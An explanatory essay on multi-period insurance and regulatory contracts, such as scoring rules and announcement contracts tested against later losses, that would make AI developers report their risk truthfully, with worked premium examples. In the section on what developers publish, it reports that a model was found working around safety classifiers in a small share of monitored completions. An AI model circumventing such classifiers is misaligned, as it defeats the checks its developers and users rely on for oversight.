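# Multi-period contracts that elicit truthful private risk estimates from AI developers

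## Why a developer would understate its risk, and what a one-period contract can do

In an announcement contract, a party states its own risk at the start, and that statement fixes the terms it faces later as its losses come in. Economists developed the theory for regulated firms and for insurance customers, who usually know more about their own risk than an insurer does. A company that builds advanced AI systems is in much the same position, because it knows more about the danger than a potential insurer or regulator does, and it gains if they think the danger is small. No announcement contract with an AI developer is publicly known, so applying the theory to AI is for now an analogy based on theorems about other industries.

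The principal is the insurer, regulator or government fund that offers the contract and wants the information. The developer's private type is what it knows about its own risk that the principal does not. In the simplest models, the type is a single number, the probability that the developer causes a loss in a given period. Economists distinguish this from moral hazard, which is the developer's unobserved choice of how much care to take. The basic models hold care fixed and cover only how the principal can learn the probability, which is already a hard problem. Holding care fixed is a large simplification for a company that changes its safeguards every few months.

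### What developers publish about their own risk

Outsiders learn about a developer's risk largely from the developer. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) note in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that AI providers typically keep their datasets, model architectures, weights and training procedures private. What developers learn from running their models is also private. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its internal monitoring had found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, a rate nobody outside the company could have measured. Anthropic also ran most of the evaluations for that release in-house.

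Anthropic grades its own risk in words. "Alignment risk" is its term for the danger that a model itself, rather than a malicious user, causes serious harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, described the earlier Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the rating for Opus 5 itself as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". On 1 September Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm to "low rather than very low", and it kept the rating at low in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September.

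It is unclear from the new wording alone what changed between July and September. Anthropic said it changed the rating because it had become less certain, after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company added that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. So "low" in September seems to mean something like "probably very low, but we are less sure". An insurer would want the estimate and the uncertainty stated separately, because it would use the estimate to set the premium and the uncertainty to set the safety margin.

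The longer documents have the same problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August rates one form of hidden misalignment in the company's models "very unlikely", and supports that rating with four narrower claims, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Readers could check whether the four claims add up to the overall rating if the report gave probabilities, but they can't do so with adverbs. Overall ratings have also been inconsistent within a document. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low" to match the body. Before the correction, an insurer that based its premium on the rating would have had to ask which one to use.

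Outside review helps somewhat. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's February case that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that rating. But a reviewer still depends on what the developer shares. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could veto publication. They say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication review.

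None of this shows that Anthropic understates its risk, and it did raise its own risk rating. But a contract needs a numerical estimate and a consequence that depends on it. The ratings "low" and "very low" don't convert into incidents per year, and no known payment depends on which one Anthropic chooses.

### A safe developer and a risky one

Suppose an incident that requires compensation costs $100m, and a developer has at most one a year. The annual probability of an incident is 0.05 for a safe developer and 0.20 for a risky one. (These figures are hypothetical, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.) A fair premium equals the expected loss, so it is $5m a year for the safe developer and $20m for the risky one.

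If the principal asks for the probability of an incident and believes the answer, the risky developer announces 0.05 and saves $15m a year. A single year's outcome won't expose the lie. The risky developer has no incident in four years out of five, and even an incident is weak evidence of a lie, because safe developers have them too. A regulator who sets inspections or deployment conditions by announced risk also gives developers a reason to understate it, since a lower number brings lighter requirements.

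Charging every developer the average premium would not solve the principal's problem either. If half the developers are safe, the average premium is $12.5m. A safe developer's expected loss is only $5m, so it has good reason to leave if it is free to do so. The premium must then rise to cover the riskier firms that stay. George Akerlof described this process in 1970. In the worst case, no insurance sells at any price. *Adverse Selection in Insurance* (Dionne, Fombaron and Mimra, 2023) takes this result as the starting point for the later work on contracts. A regulator that could compel membership would keep the safe firms in, but it still would not know which firms were safe.

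The principal therefore wants an incentive-compatible contract, meaning one that pays the developer at least as much for telling the truth as for any lie.

### Screening with a menu of policies

The principal can offer several policies and infer the type from the developer's choice. Joseph Stiglitz worked this out in 1977 for an insurer with no competitors. In the version that Dionne and colleagues set out, a buyer has wealth W and may lose an amount D with probability p. A policy C consists of a premium α and a payout β, where β is what the buyer receives after an accident, net of the premium. The buyer's expected utility is

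V(C | p) = p · U(W − D + β) + (1 − p) · U(W − α)

where U is a concave function of wealth. Concavity makes the buyer risk averse: it would rather pay somewhat more than its expected loss than face the loss itself.

The insurer chooses the menu that maximises its profit, subject to two kinds of constraint. The participation constraint requires that each type do at least as well with its own policy as with no insurance. The self-selection constraint requires that each type do at least as well with its own policy as with the one meant for the other type.

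Suppose, for example, that each developer has $200m of wealth and that its utility is the square root of its wealth. An insurer that could observe each developer's type would sell both of them full cover at the highest price each would pay, which is about $22.7m for the risky developer and $5.8m for the safe one. If the insurer cannot observe types, it cannot stop the risky developer from buying full cover at $5.8m.

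So it makes the cheap policy less attractive by reducing its cover. This hurts a risky developer more than a safe one, because the risky developer is four times as likely to need the missing cover. Suppose there is one risky developer for every twenty safe ones. The most profitable menu then offers full cover for about $14.7m, or cover of about $44m, less than half the loss, for $2.8m. The risky developer is indifferent between the two and takes full cover. The safe developer strictly prefers the smaller policy, but is only as well off with it as with no insurance.

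The risky developer would have paid up to $22.7m a year but pays $14.7m. The difference of roughly $8m a year is its information rent, the gain a party must keep so that it has no reason to misstate its type. The safe developer keeps no rent. The $14.7m price is also below the risky developer's fair premium, so the insurer loses about $5.3m a year on that developer and recovers the money from the twenty safe ones, at about $0.6m each.

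Only the amounts depend on the square root. Stiglitz proved that, for any two types with the same concave utility, an insurer that serves both gives the high risk full cover and a rent, and the low risk partial cover and no rent. Dionne and colleagues report that Chade and Schlee extended this result in 2012 to any distribution of types, with full cover for the highest risk and less than full cover for everyone else.

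The insurer will not always serve both types. Each extra dollar of cover for safe developers forces it to charge risky ones less, so if risky developers are common enough, it stops insuring the safe ones. In the example, this happens once there is more than about one risky developer for every ten safe ones. The insurer then sells only full cover at $22.7m, which only the risky developers buy. This reveals which developers are risky, but it would be a poor way to cover AI incidents.

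The model's assumptions weaken it as an analogy for AI developers. It assumes that the buyer is risk averse and that the possible loss is smaller than the buyer's wealth, so the buyer cannot go bankrupt. The menu works because a risky developer is afraid of having to pay the $56m that the small policy leaves uncovered. A developer that could leave most of that bill to its creditors and victims would not fear it much, and would take the small, cheap policy. The model also assumes that the insurer can stop a buyer from getting more cover elsewhere, and it leaves out moral hazard.

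A large company may also be close to risk neutral, caring only about its average payment. It then doesn't mind partial cover, and it values full cover at no more than the expected loss. It therefore needs a reason other than fear of an uninsured loss to report its risk truthfully.

### Paying by the accuracy of the announcement

A direct method from forecasting is the scoring rule, which makes a forecaster's payment depend on the probability it stated and on what then happened. The rule is proper if the forecaster maximizes its expected payment by stating the probability it believes. In *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures*, Braverman and Oshri (2014) begin with the reason for such rules: an expert paid a fixed fee has no incentive to forecast accurately, because the fee is the same whatever happens.

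The quadratic rule is a standard example. Applied to the two developers as a charge, it works like this. The developer announces a probability q, and at the end of the year it pays

$100m × (x − q)²

where x is 1 if an incident happened and 0 if none did. A developer that announces 0.20 pays $64m after an incident and $4m after a quiet year. One that announces 0.05 pays $90.25m after an incident and $0.25m after a quiet year. A low announcement thus buys a small bill in the likely case at the price of a larger bill in the unlikely one, and whether that is a good bargain depends on the true probability.

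| Expected payment | If it announces 0.20 | If it announces 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky developer (true probability 0.20) | $16.00m | $18.25m |
| Safe developer (true probability 0.05) | $7.00m | $4.75m |

Each type pays least by telling the truth. The general formula shows why. If the true probability is p, the expected payment is

$100m × [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²]

The developer cannot change the term that depends only on p. The other term is the square of the difference between its report q and its true estimate p, so it is zero only when the two are equal.

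Braverman and Oshri give a geometric account that covers every rule of this kind, not just the quadratic one. They treat payments to an expert and use a convex curve; for a charge, the curve is concave. Plotted against the true probability p, an honest developer's expected payment, $100m × p(1 − p), forms an arch. Announcing q selects the straight line that touches the arch at q. The developer pays the line's height at probability 1 if there is an incident and its height at probability 0 if there is none, so the expected payment is the line's height at the developer's true p. Every such line lies above the arch except where it touches, so the developer pays least in expectation by announcing its true p. Any strictly concave curve would work, and the principal can choose one that bends most where accuracy matters most to it.

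For a risk-neutral developer with enough money this is a theorem, and it needs only one period. It has drawbacks, the most obvious being participation. A developer that could refuse would not agree to pay $16m a year to be scored. The principal can hand back a fixed sum without changing the incentives, because the sum does not depend on the announcement. But it cannot tell risky developers from safe ones when it sets the sum. If it pays every developer $16m so that the risky one breaks even, the safe one comes out $11.25m ahead. This rent goes to the safe developer, the reverse of Stiglitz's menu, and only a principal that can compel participation can avoid paying it.

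The rule also assumes that the developer already has a belief to report. This assumption is Braverman and Oshri's main complaint about the earlier literature. They point out that an expert who must pay for research will do it only if the better forecast earns more than the research costs. In the example, a developer that thinks itself equally likely to be safe or risky can honestly report 0.125 and expect to pay about $10.94m. If it first learned its type, it would expect to pay about $10.38m. Learning its type is therefore worth about $0.56m to it, and a serious programme of safety evaluations could easily cost more. A proper scoring rule stops a developer from lying about what it knows, but it may not give the developer enough reason to find out more.

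Braverman and Oshri's remedy is an auction in which several experts bid for the forecasting job and the runner-up's bid sets the winner's terms. This works better for choosing between medical laboratories than for an AI developer, because the developer's rivals lack comparable access to its systems.

### Where one period falls short

A risky developer pays $64m after an incident if it was honest and $90.25m if it was not. Many companies could not afford either sum. Under limited liability, a developer pays no more than its assets, bond and insurance can cover, and this limit can remove the incentive to be honest. If the payment is capped at $50m, the risky developer owes $50m after an incident whether it announced 0.20 or 0.05. Only the quiet-year bill depends on the announcement: $4m for 0.20 and $0.25m for 0.05. The developer therefore lies, because it expects to pay $13.2m if honest and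 $10.2m if not. If it can announce any number, it announces zero, as does every developer whose true probability of an incident is below one half.

The principal can restore the incentive to be honest by charging $50m × (x − q)² instead, so that no bill can exceed $50m. But this makes the penalty for lying smaller, because the risky developer's false announcement now costs it $1.125m on average, compared with $2.25m under the uncapped rule. A contract with capped payments can still elicit truthful forecasts as long as very little else depends on the forecast.

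In insurance and regulation, much else depends on the developer's announcement. If the principal uses it to set the premium, the risky developer gains $15m by lying, so a penalty of $1.125m or $2.25m won't deter it. For a risk-neutral firm, the smallest sufficient penalty is easy to find. Suppose a contract meant for the safe developer charges it $5m a year on average, with a larger bill in an incident year than in a quiet one. A risky developer that took this contract would be 15 percentage points more likely to have an incident year, so each $1m of difference between the two bills would add $0.15m to its expected payment. To raise that payment from $5m to the $20m it would owe by telling the truth, the difference must be $100m, which is the whole loss from an incident. The safe developer would then bear the full cost of its own incidents, and the contract would provide no insurance.

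With a $50m cap, the bills with and without an incident can differ by at most about $47.4m, so the risky developer expects to pay only $12.1m under the safe developer's contract. The principal must either leave the risky developer a rent of about $7.9m a year or charge the safe developer more than its risk warrants. No scoring formula can avoid this choice if the contract lasts one year and the only evidence is whether an incident happened.

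The principal could settle for less information. Singh and colleagues treat AI regulation as keeping non-compliant providers out of the market and compliant ones in, with capped payoffs. The provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence, which sets the maximum price it may charge for its service, depending on the evidence that later appears. For the two developers, suppose the fee is $10m and the licence is worth $12.5m after a quiet year and nothing after an incident. The risky developer expects to get back exactly its $10m and has no reason to enter, while the safe one expects $11.875m and enters. Neither can lose more than the fee, so limited liability is not a problem for a developer that can raise $10m in advance.

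But the licence only sorts developers into two groups, without yielding a probability, and it works only if it controls everything the developer earns from entering. A risky developer that expects other profits, such as investment that flows to whoever is on the market, will enter anyway. Singh and colleagues also prove that perfect sorting is possible only if every random mixture of non-compliant systems is itself non-compliant. (The set of non-compliant evidence distributions must also be closed, a technical condition.) A single ceiling on the probability of an incident meets the mixture condition. A checklist often does not, because a provider can choose at random between two models that each fail a different item, and the mixture may pass every item. Singh and colleagues tested the theory on rules about fairness and spurious features, which are very different from $100m incidents.

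Risk aversion distorts the announcement even when the developer can pay. If the two developers again have $200m and square-root utility, and the principal charges them by the uncapped quadratic rule, the risky one does best by announcing about 0.23 and the safe one about 0.065. Both therefore overstate their risk, accepting a larger bill in quiet years in return for a smaller one after an incident. The principal cannot correct these numbers without knowing how much each developer dislikes risk. Braverman and Oshri mention several repairs, including a rule by Hossain and Okui that elicits truthful forecasts whatever the forecaster's attitude to risk. In experiments, it drew better probabilities than the quadratic rule. Such a rule removes the distortion but does not solve the problem of a developer that cannot pay.

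The last difficulty is that a single year provides little evidence of a developer's risk. A principal that begins with even odds between safe and risky, and then sees a year without incident, should still put the chance that the developer is risky at about 46%. The contract therefore has to attach the whole penalty for a false announcement to one rare bad outcome, which is why the sums are so large. Over ten years, a risky developer has no incident about 11% of the time and a safe one about 60%, so the principal can begin to tell them apart. A principal that can wait that long can also divide the penalty into several smaller payments, which a developer with limited funds is more likely to be able to afford and a risk-averse one has less reason to fear.

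## Writing the contract: an announcement tested against later losses

Signing the same one-year contract ten times does not make it better at revealing risk. Under the uncapped quadratic charge, lying costs the risky developer an average of $22.5m over ten years and saves it $150m in premiums, the same ratio as in a single year.

Baron and Besanko (1984), in *Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship*, studied the general problem of a regulator and a firm that privately knows its costs, assuming that the regulator could commit to a policy for the whole relationship. If the firm's costs never change, the best long-term contract repeats the best one-period contract in every period. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, report this result and find the same in their own two-period model.

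The firm's advantage comes from what it knows when it signs. That knowledge applies equally to every later period, so the firm can keep the same rent in each. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm's cost is a fixed parameter minus its effort, with no random component. Once the firm has revealed the parameter through its choice of contract, the regulator would learn nothing from another year of costs. The regulator does best to promise that it will ignore in the second period what it learned in the first, because a firm that expected the regulator to use the information would need a larger reward for revealing it.

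Incidents are different because they depend partly on luck. An incident in one year is four times as likely for the risky developer as for the safe one. Incidents in two consecutive years are sixteen times as likely, with a probability of 0.04 against 0.0025. Two separate one-year contracts don't use that second ratio because each covers one year in isolation. Experience rating uses it by setting later premiums according to losses in earlier periods. Dionne and colleagues give this as the reason that long insurance contracts can beat repeated short ones even when the buyer's risk never changes.

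### A menu that lasts two years

The shortest contract of this kind lasts two years. Cooper and Hayes, in *Multi-period insurance contracts* (1987), started from Stiglitz's menu and let the second year's premium and cover depend on whether the buyer had an accident in the first. They assumed that the insurer could see every accident and that both sides were fully committed, so neither could leave or change the contract after signing, even if both would then prefer to.

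The self-selection constraint is the same as before, except that it counts both years. The high-risk buyer gets full cover on the same terms in both years, whether or not it has an accident. Nobody wants to pose as a high risk, so varying those terms would add uncertainty for a risk-averse buyer without exposing any false reports. The low-risk buyer gets partial cover with experience rating: its premium rises and its cover shrinks after an accident, and the reverse happens after a year without one.

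The running example shows how large an effect one extra year can have. As before, there is one risky developer for every twenty safe ones. Each has square-root utility and starts each year with $200m. Suppose also that the insurer can withdraw cover after an incident but cannot add to the developer's loss from a second one. The best two-year menu then has two options. The risky developer takes full cover for about $19.9m a year, and the safe developer takes the following policy.

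| Safe developer's policy | Premium | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| Year one | $2.8m | $45m |
| Year two, after a quiet year | $0.3m | $53m |
| Year two, after an incident | $54m | none |

The second year cuts the risky developer's rent from about $8m a year to about $2.9m. Most of that reduction comes from the last row of the table, because a risky developer that took the policy would have that outcome one time in five, compared with one time in twenty for a safe developer.

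That row is also implausible as a commercial contract. After an incident, the safe developer pays back more than the $45m it received, so its first-year cover is closer to a loan. The developer would leave the contract at the end of year one if it could. The assumption of full commitment rules this out, but it leaves open whether anyone could enforce such a promise.

Cooper and Hayes found that the adjustments are largest with a single insurer, though they also appear when insurers compete. The same pattern holds with more than two periods. But their insurer infers each buyer's type from the policy chosen, as Stiglitz's insurer does, and never asks for a number. It therefore has to design a separate schedule of later terms for each type.

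### The announcement contract, step by step

Dionne, in *Adverse Selection and Repeated Insurance Contracts* (1983, reprinted 1992), proposed that the insurer simply ask customers for their risk, then check each answer against the customer's record. Dionne and Lasserre (1985), in *Adverse Selection, Repeated Insurance Contracts and Announcement Strategy*, developed the idea into a contract that removes the inefficiency altogether, under strong assumptions. For an AI developer, it would run as follows:

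1. Before the first year, the developer announces its type, d. It cannot revise this later, although it can cancel.
2. It buys full cover at the full-information premium for that type, α(d), which is what the insurer would charge if it could observe the type directly. With the figures above, this is $5.8m a year for a developer that announces "safe" and $22.7m for one that announces "risky".
3. After each year, the insurer works out the developer's average recorded loss so far. It compares this with the expected loss that the announcement implies, plus a margin for bad luck. If the average is lower, the next premium is again α(d).
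4. If it is not, the next premium is the penalty premium, α(k). The insurer repeats the test every year, and the developer returns to α(d) once its average has recovered.

In symbols, if θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the losses recorded in the N years in which the developer has bought cover, then

next premium = α(d) if (θ₁ + … + θ_N)/N < E(d) + δ(d, N), and α(k) otherwise

where E(d) is the announced expected loss, $5m or $20m a year, and δ(d, N) is the margin.

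The penalty premium has to be so high that even a risky developer would rather have no insurance than pay it. In the example, that means any premium above $22.7m. A developer might therefore drop out, but N counts only the years in which it bought cover, so its record would stay as bad as it was when it left. To repair the record, it has to keep buying cover at the penalty premium and have quiet years.

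The test came from work on moral hazard. Rubinstein and Yaari (1983), in *Repeated Insurance Contracts and Moral Hazard*, used it to make the owner of an asset take proper care when the insurer cannot observe that care. Their version has no announcement, because the insurer already knows what it would pay in claims if the owner took proper care. Rubinstein had earlier applied the same kind of test to courts deciding when to punish an offence that may have been an accident, so the principal need not be an insurer.

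Testing an announced risk is easier than testing care. An owner can watch its record and take less care whenever the record is good enough to absorb more losses, and Rubinstein and Yaari needed a long proof to show that the owner does not gain from doing so. A developer with a fixed type has nothing to adjust after its announcement, so its average loss will approach its true risk over time.

The insurer could skip the announcement and set premiums by past losses alone. Dionne and Lasserre (1984), a working paper with the same title as their 1985 article, compared the two approaches and found that only the one with an announcement always reaches an efficient outcome when the number of periods is very large. The announcement lets the insurer charge the right premium from the first year, when it has no loss record, and gives it a figure to test later losses against.

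### How much bad luck to allow

The margin is difficult to set, and Rubinstein and Yaari explain why two simple choices don't work. If the margin is zero, an honest developer fails the test infinitely often, because its average loss keeps crossing the expected value. If the margin is a fixed positive amount, an honest developer is safe in the long run, but so is one that cheats by less than that amount.

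A fixed margin would be enough if there were only two types of developer. The insurer could set the limit at, for example, $12m a year, between the safe developer's $5m and the risky one's $20m, and each developer's average annual loss would eventually settle on its own side of that limit. But real developers could have any probability of an incident. Under a fixed $12m limit, a developer with a true probability of 0.11 could announce 0.05 and go undetected indefinitely. The margin therefore has to shrink to zero, but slowly enough to avoid penalizing honest developers.

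Dionne and Lasserre use

δ(d, N) = √(2γσ² log log N / N), with γ greater than 1

where σ² is the variance of the yearly loss for the announced type and the logarithms are natural ones. For a developer that announces 0.05, σ² is 0.05 × 0.95 times the square of $100m, so σ is about $21.8m.

The formula comes from the law of the iterated logarithm. The standard deviation of an average of N independent yearly losses is σ/√N. An insurer that ran a single test could set the margin at about two standard deviations and rarely fail an honest developer. But this insurer tests every year without end, and even a small chance of failure in each year will produce repeated failures. The theorem gives the size of the largest swings that keep recurring, which is √(2 log log N) standard deviations. Any γ above 1 puts the limit just outside these swings, so with probability 1 an honest developer fails only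 finitely many times. Rubinstein and Yaari point out that an honest party may fail infinitely often if γ is exactly 1.

The extra factor grows slowly. With γ at 1.1, the margin is 1.4 standard deviations after ten years, 1.7 after fifty and 2.4 after a million. The standard deviation shrinks much faster than the factor grows, so the margin still goes to zero. If a risky developer announced 0.05, its average loss approaches $20m a year while the limit approaches $5m, so from some year onwards it fails every test.

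Rubinstein and Yaari note that the insurer can use any margin that shrinks to zero and is never smaller than this formula requires. The long-run result also survives any change to the first few years, or even the first fifty, because it concerns only what happens eventually. This flexibility is convenient for a contract designer, but the theorem therefore gives no guidance on the early years, and a contract with an AI developer might not last beyond them.

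### What the theorem says

Dionne and Lasserre's theorem is about a contract with no end date. As the number of periods goes to infinity, the insurer's best strategy is the test just described, and the buyer's best strategy is to announce its true type and buy cover every year. Each type then gets full insurance at its full-information premium, which is what the insurer would charge if it knew the type from the start.

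In the example, the safe developer gets full cover for $5.8m, whereas the one-year menu gave it less than half that cover. The risky developer pays the whole $22.7m and keeps no information rent. The insurer earns about $0.8m a year on each safe developer instead of $0.6m, and earns $2.7m on the risky one instead of losing $5.3m.

The insurer keeps all of the gain because the theorem assumes a monopolist. The safe developer pays so much for full cover that it is no better off than with no insurance. For the moral-hazard version, Rubinstein and Yaari show that a public agency that only needs to break even can use the same kind of test and pass the whole gain to the insured. The same reasoning applies to an announced risk, so a government fund could charge $5m and $20m and still get honest answers in the long run.

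Unlike the one-year menu, the contract also works on a risk-neutral company, if the company cares only about its average payment over the years. If it lies, after a finite number of cheap years it either pays the penalty premium every year or goes without insurance and bears losses averaging $20m a year. Either way, it does no better on average than if it had announced the truth.

The assumptions are demanding:

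- The contract lasts forever, and the buyer cares about its average utility per year, with no discounting of later years.
- The buyer's type never changes, and its losses in different years are independent.
- There is no moral hazard, so the buyer cannot affect its own risk.
- The insurer keeps to the rule it announced and can stop the buyer from getting cover elsewhere.

The first assumption makes the theorem very strong but also hard to use. What happens in any finite number of years has no effect on an infinite average, so an honest developer doesn't mind being penalised by mistake for a decade, and a liar gains nothing from a decade of low premiums. Real companies would care a great deal about both, so the theorem applies to AI developers only as an analogy.

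In Dionne and Lasserre's model the insurer sees only the losses that the buyer claims, so a buyer that lied about its risk could protect its record by hiding some of them. This is a limited problem, because the buyer must pay for any loss it hides. Suppose that a fund charges fair premiums, and a risky developer announces 0.05 and then conceals three out of every four incidents, so that its recorded losses average $5m a year. It pays $5m a year in premiums and $15m a year for the hidden incidents. The total is the same $20m it would have paid if it had been honest, but it has given up most of its cover. This protection fails if the developer can hide an incident without paying for it, for instance because the victims never learn who harmed them.

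### The test in its first fifty years

With γ = 1.1, the formula gives no usable margin for either developer in the first two years. When N = 1, log N is zero, so log log N is undefined. When N = 2, log log N is negative, so the margin would be the square root of a negative number. The insurer needs a separate rule for these two years, and the simplest is to start testing at the end of year three.

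The formula then starts out far too strict. The margin at the end of year three is $5.7m, about the same as in year 42, although three years of data provide almost no evidence of the developer's risk. The limit is $10.7m a year, so a single $100m incident, which averages $33.3m a year over three years, exceeds it. Through year six, one incident is enough to trigger the penalty premium, and an honest safe developer has at least one in that period with probability 0.265.

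A safe developer whose only incident comes in year three pays the penalty premium for four years. Its average falls to $25m, $20m and $16.7m over the three quiet years after the incident, but stays above the limit each time. At the end of year seven, the average is $14.3m and the limit about $15.0m, so the developer passes and its premium returns to $5.8m in year eight.

From year seven, the test allows one incident. After ten years, the limit is $14.3m a year, so a developer with one incident passes (an average of $10m) and a developer with two fails ($20m). The number allowed rises to two in year 16 and reaches five in year 48. The table gives the chance of failing the test at the end of selected years, for a truthful safe developer and for a risky one that announced 0.05.

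| Years on record | Incidents allowed | Honest safe developer fails | Risky developer posing as safe fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 26.5% | 73.8% |
| 10 | 1 | 8.6% | 62.4% |
| 20 | 2 | 7.5% | 79.4% |
| 50 | 5 | 3.8% | 95.2% |

Fifty years of annual data thus reduce both error rates to about 4% or 5%. That would be a respectable test, but fifty years is too long to wait. After ten years, more than a third of the liars still pass.

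Raising γ mostly exchanges one error for the other. With γ = 2, the test allows six incidents in fifty years instead of five. Honest safe developers then fail only 1.2% of the time, but the share of liars who pass rises from 4.8% to 10.3%. Any γ above 1 gives the same result in the long run, so the theorem provides no basis for choosing one value over another.

The table also understates how often honest developers fail, because it shows each test separately and the insurer runs one every year. An honest safe developer has about a 27% chance of failing at least once in its first ten years and about a 37% chance over fifty years, so most of the risk comes early, when the formula is least sensible.

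The penalty therefore needs to be able to end. Rubinstein and Yaari contrast their test with one by Roy Radner, in which punishment, once begun, lasts until the relationship ends. If the insurer followed that rule, more than a third of honest safe developers would be paying the penalty premium permanently by year fifty. Rubinstein and Yaari preferred a penalty that stops when the record recovers, partly because it is closer to what insurers do. Such a penalty also preserves the incentive after a failure, because a party that has failed can still end the penalty by improving its record.

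### Contracts that end

*Adverse selection and finite-horizon insurance contracts* (Dionne and Lasserre, 1987) showed that a contract with an end date can come close to the outcome of the same economists' infinite-horizon theorem from two years earlier. The contract keeps the announcement, the test and the possibility of returning to the old terms. Dionne and Lasserre proved that, if the contract is long enough, each party's expected utility is at least its full-information utility (what it would get if the insurer could observe everyone's type) minus a small amount ε. The high-risk buyer gets exactly its full-information utility, while the other parties may get up to ε less.

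Honest low-risk buyers who have bad luck bear part of the burden of the shorter contract. When the insurer mistakes them for high risks, they choose to go without cover. Dionne and colleagues report that all low-risk buyers take out insurance in the first period and that most have full cover throughout. For AI incidents, even a few uninsured developers would matter, since a developer that drops out after an incident has no insurance to pay the victims of the next one. A regulator could prevent this by making cover compulsory, but it would then force some honest developers to pay the penalty premium.

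An end date also gives honest buyers a reason to manipulate the record. They have no such reason in an infinite contract, because a few bad years don't matter to them. When each year counts, an unlucky low-risk buyer may prefer to go without cover for a year to get past a test and back to the low premium. The insurer's record then has gaps left by both honest and dishonest buyers.

Dionne and Lasserre also found that, with enough periods and no discounting, their contract does better than offering Stiglitz's menu again every year. The insurer earns more by asking for an announcement than by using the record alone to sort buyers after the fact.

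*Dynamic Insurance and Adverse Selection* (Janssen and Karamychev, 2001) suggests that the gains from shorter contracts can be large. It studies competing insurers whose contracts last a fixed number of periods and depend on past accidents. When an equilibrium exists, these contracts improve on ones that ignore the past, and they charge less to buyers with better records. In the paper's simulations, contracts whose terms change over time can remove more than 60% of the loss that low-risk buyers suffer because insurers cannot tell them apart from high-risk buyers. That figure depends heavily on the parameters, and an equilibrium exists only when low-risk buyers are a fairly small share of the market.

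The weak point in the 1987 result is its requirement that the contract last "long enough". Suppose the example contract lasts ten years, testing starts after year three, and both developers buy cover every year. An honest safe developer pays the penalty premium for about one of the ten years on average. A risky developer posing as safe pays it for about four years and pays the safe developer's premium of $5.8m for the other six.

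If the penalty premium is just above $22.7m, which is all the infinite-horizon theorem requires, the liar pays about $125m over the ten years, compared with $227m if it had told the truth. A ten-year contract therefore needs a much higher penalty premium to make lying more expensive than honesty, and honest safe developers will sometimes have to pay it too.

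## Setting the penalty when future payments are discounted

A decade of lying matters a great deal in a contract that ends, though it doesn't in Dionne and Lasserre's infinite contract. A developer that understates its risk saves money from the first year and pays a penalty much later, if at all, so lying appeals most to a developer that badly wants money now. Dionne and colleagues note that discounting generally reduces the incentive to tell the truth in repeated relationships, because people who care less about the future are harder to deter with future consequences.

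### The condition for honesty

The discount factor, v, is the value today of one dollar due a year later. Suppose that a lie saves the developer an amount s at the start of each year, and that the principal tests the announcement once, at the end of year T. A liar fails the test with probability f and then pays a lump sum K, which replaces the penalty premiums of the longer contract. A risk-neutral developer that cannot leave will tell the truth if

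s × (1 + v + v² + … + vᵀ⁻¹) ≤ f × vᵀ × K

The left side is all the premiums saved and the right side is the expected penalty, both valued at signing.

A government fund charges the same two developers fair premiums of $5m and $20m a year. The test comes at the end of year 10 and allows one incident. A risky developer that announces a risk of 0.05 saves $15m a year and fails the test with probability 0.624. At a discount factor of 0.95, ten years of savings are worth $120.4m at signing. A dollar due in ten years is worth about 60 cents at signing, and the liar pays the penalty with probability 0.624, so each dollar of penalty offsets about 37 cents of savings. The smallest penalty that deters the lie is therefore about $322m.

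| Discount factor | Value of the savings at signing | Smallest sufficient penalty | Honest safe developer's expected penalty, in year-10 dollars | The same, valued at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | $150.0m | $240m | $20.7m | $20.7m |
| 0.95 | $120.4m | $322m | $27.7m | $16.6m |
| 0.80 | $66.9m | $1.0bn | $86.0m | $9.2m |
| 0.60 | $37.3m | $9.9bn | $851m | $5.1m |

An impatient developer also values the later savings less, but this effect is small by comparison. When the annual discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the value of the savings falls by about two-thirds, while the value of a dollar due in ten years falls from 60 cents to 0.6 cents.

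The last two columns show the cost of false alarms. An honest safe developer fails the test with probability 0.086 and then pays the whole penalty. It could avoid this risk by announcing 0.20, assuming that the fund doesn't test developers that call themselves risky, but it would then pay an extra $15m every year. Valued at signing, false alarms cost it 13.8% as much as those extra payments, equivalent to about $2.1m a year, so it still prefers to tell the truth. This percentage is the same at every discount factor because it equals the ratio of the two failure probabilities.

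A safe developer pays the equivalent of $7.1m a year for $5m of risk, so it has reason to refuse the contract if it can. The fund could cut the safe developer's premium to $2.6m so that the developer breaks even. But that raises the gain from lying to $17.4m a year, so the penalty at a discount factor of 0.95 must rise from $322m to $374m.

These averages also don't show how large the loss can be. At a discount factor of 0.80, an honest, safe developer has about a one in twelve chance of owing $1bn through bad luck, and few companies would be indifferent to that risk.

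### How impatient AI developers are

A company's borrowing rate is a reasonable starting point for its discount factor, since a company that lies gains money now and pays the penalty later, much as a borrower does. Mint's *Anthropic offers Blackstone double-digit yield in chip-financing deal*, citing the Financial Times, puts the coupon on $9bn of Anthropic-backed junior debt at 10%. Borrowers with similar ratings pay about 7% in public markets, and Anthropic had paid 8.5% four months earlier. A rate of 10% gives a discount factor of about 0.91 and a penalty of $421m in the example.

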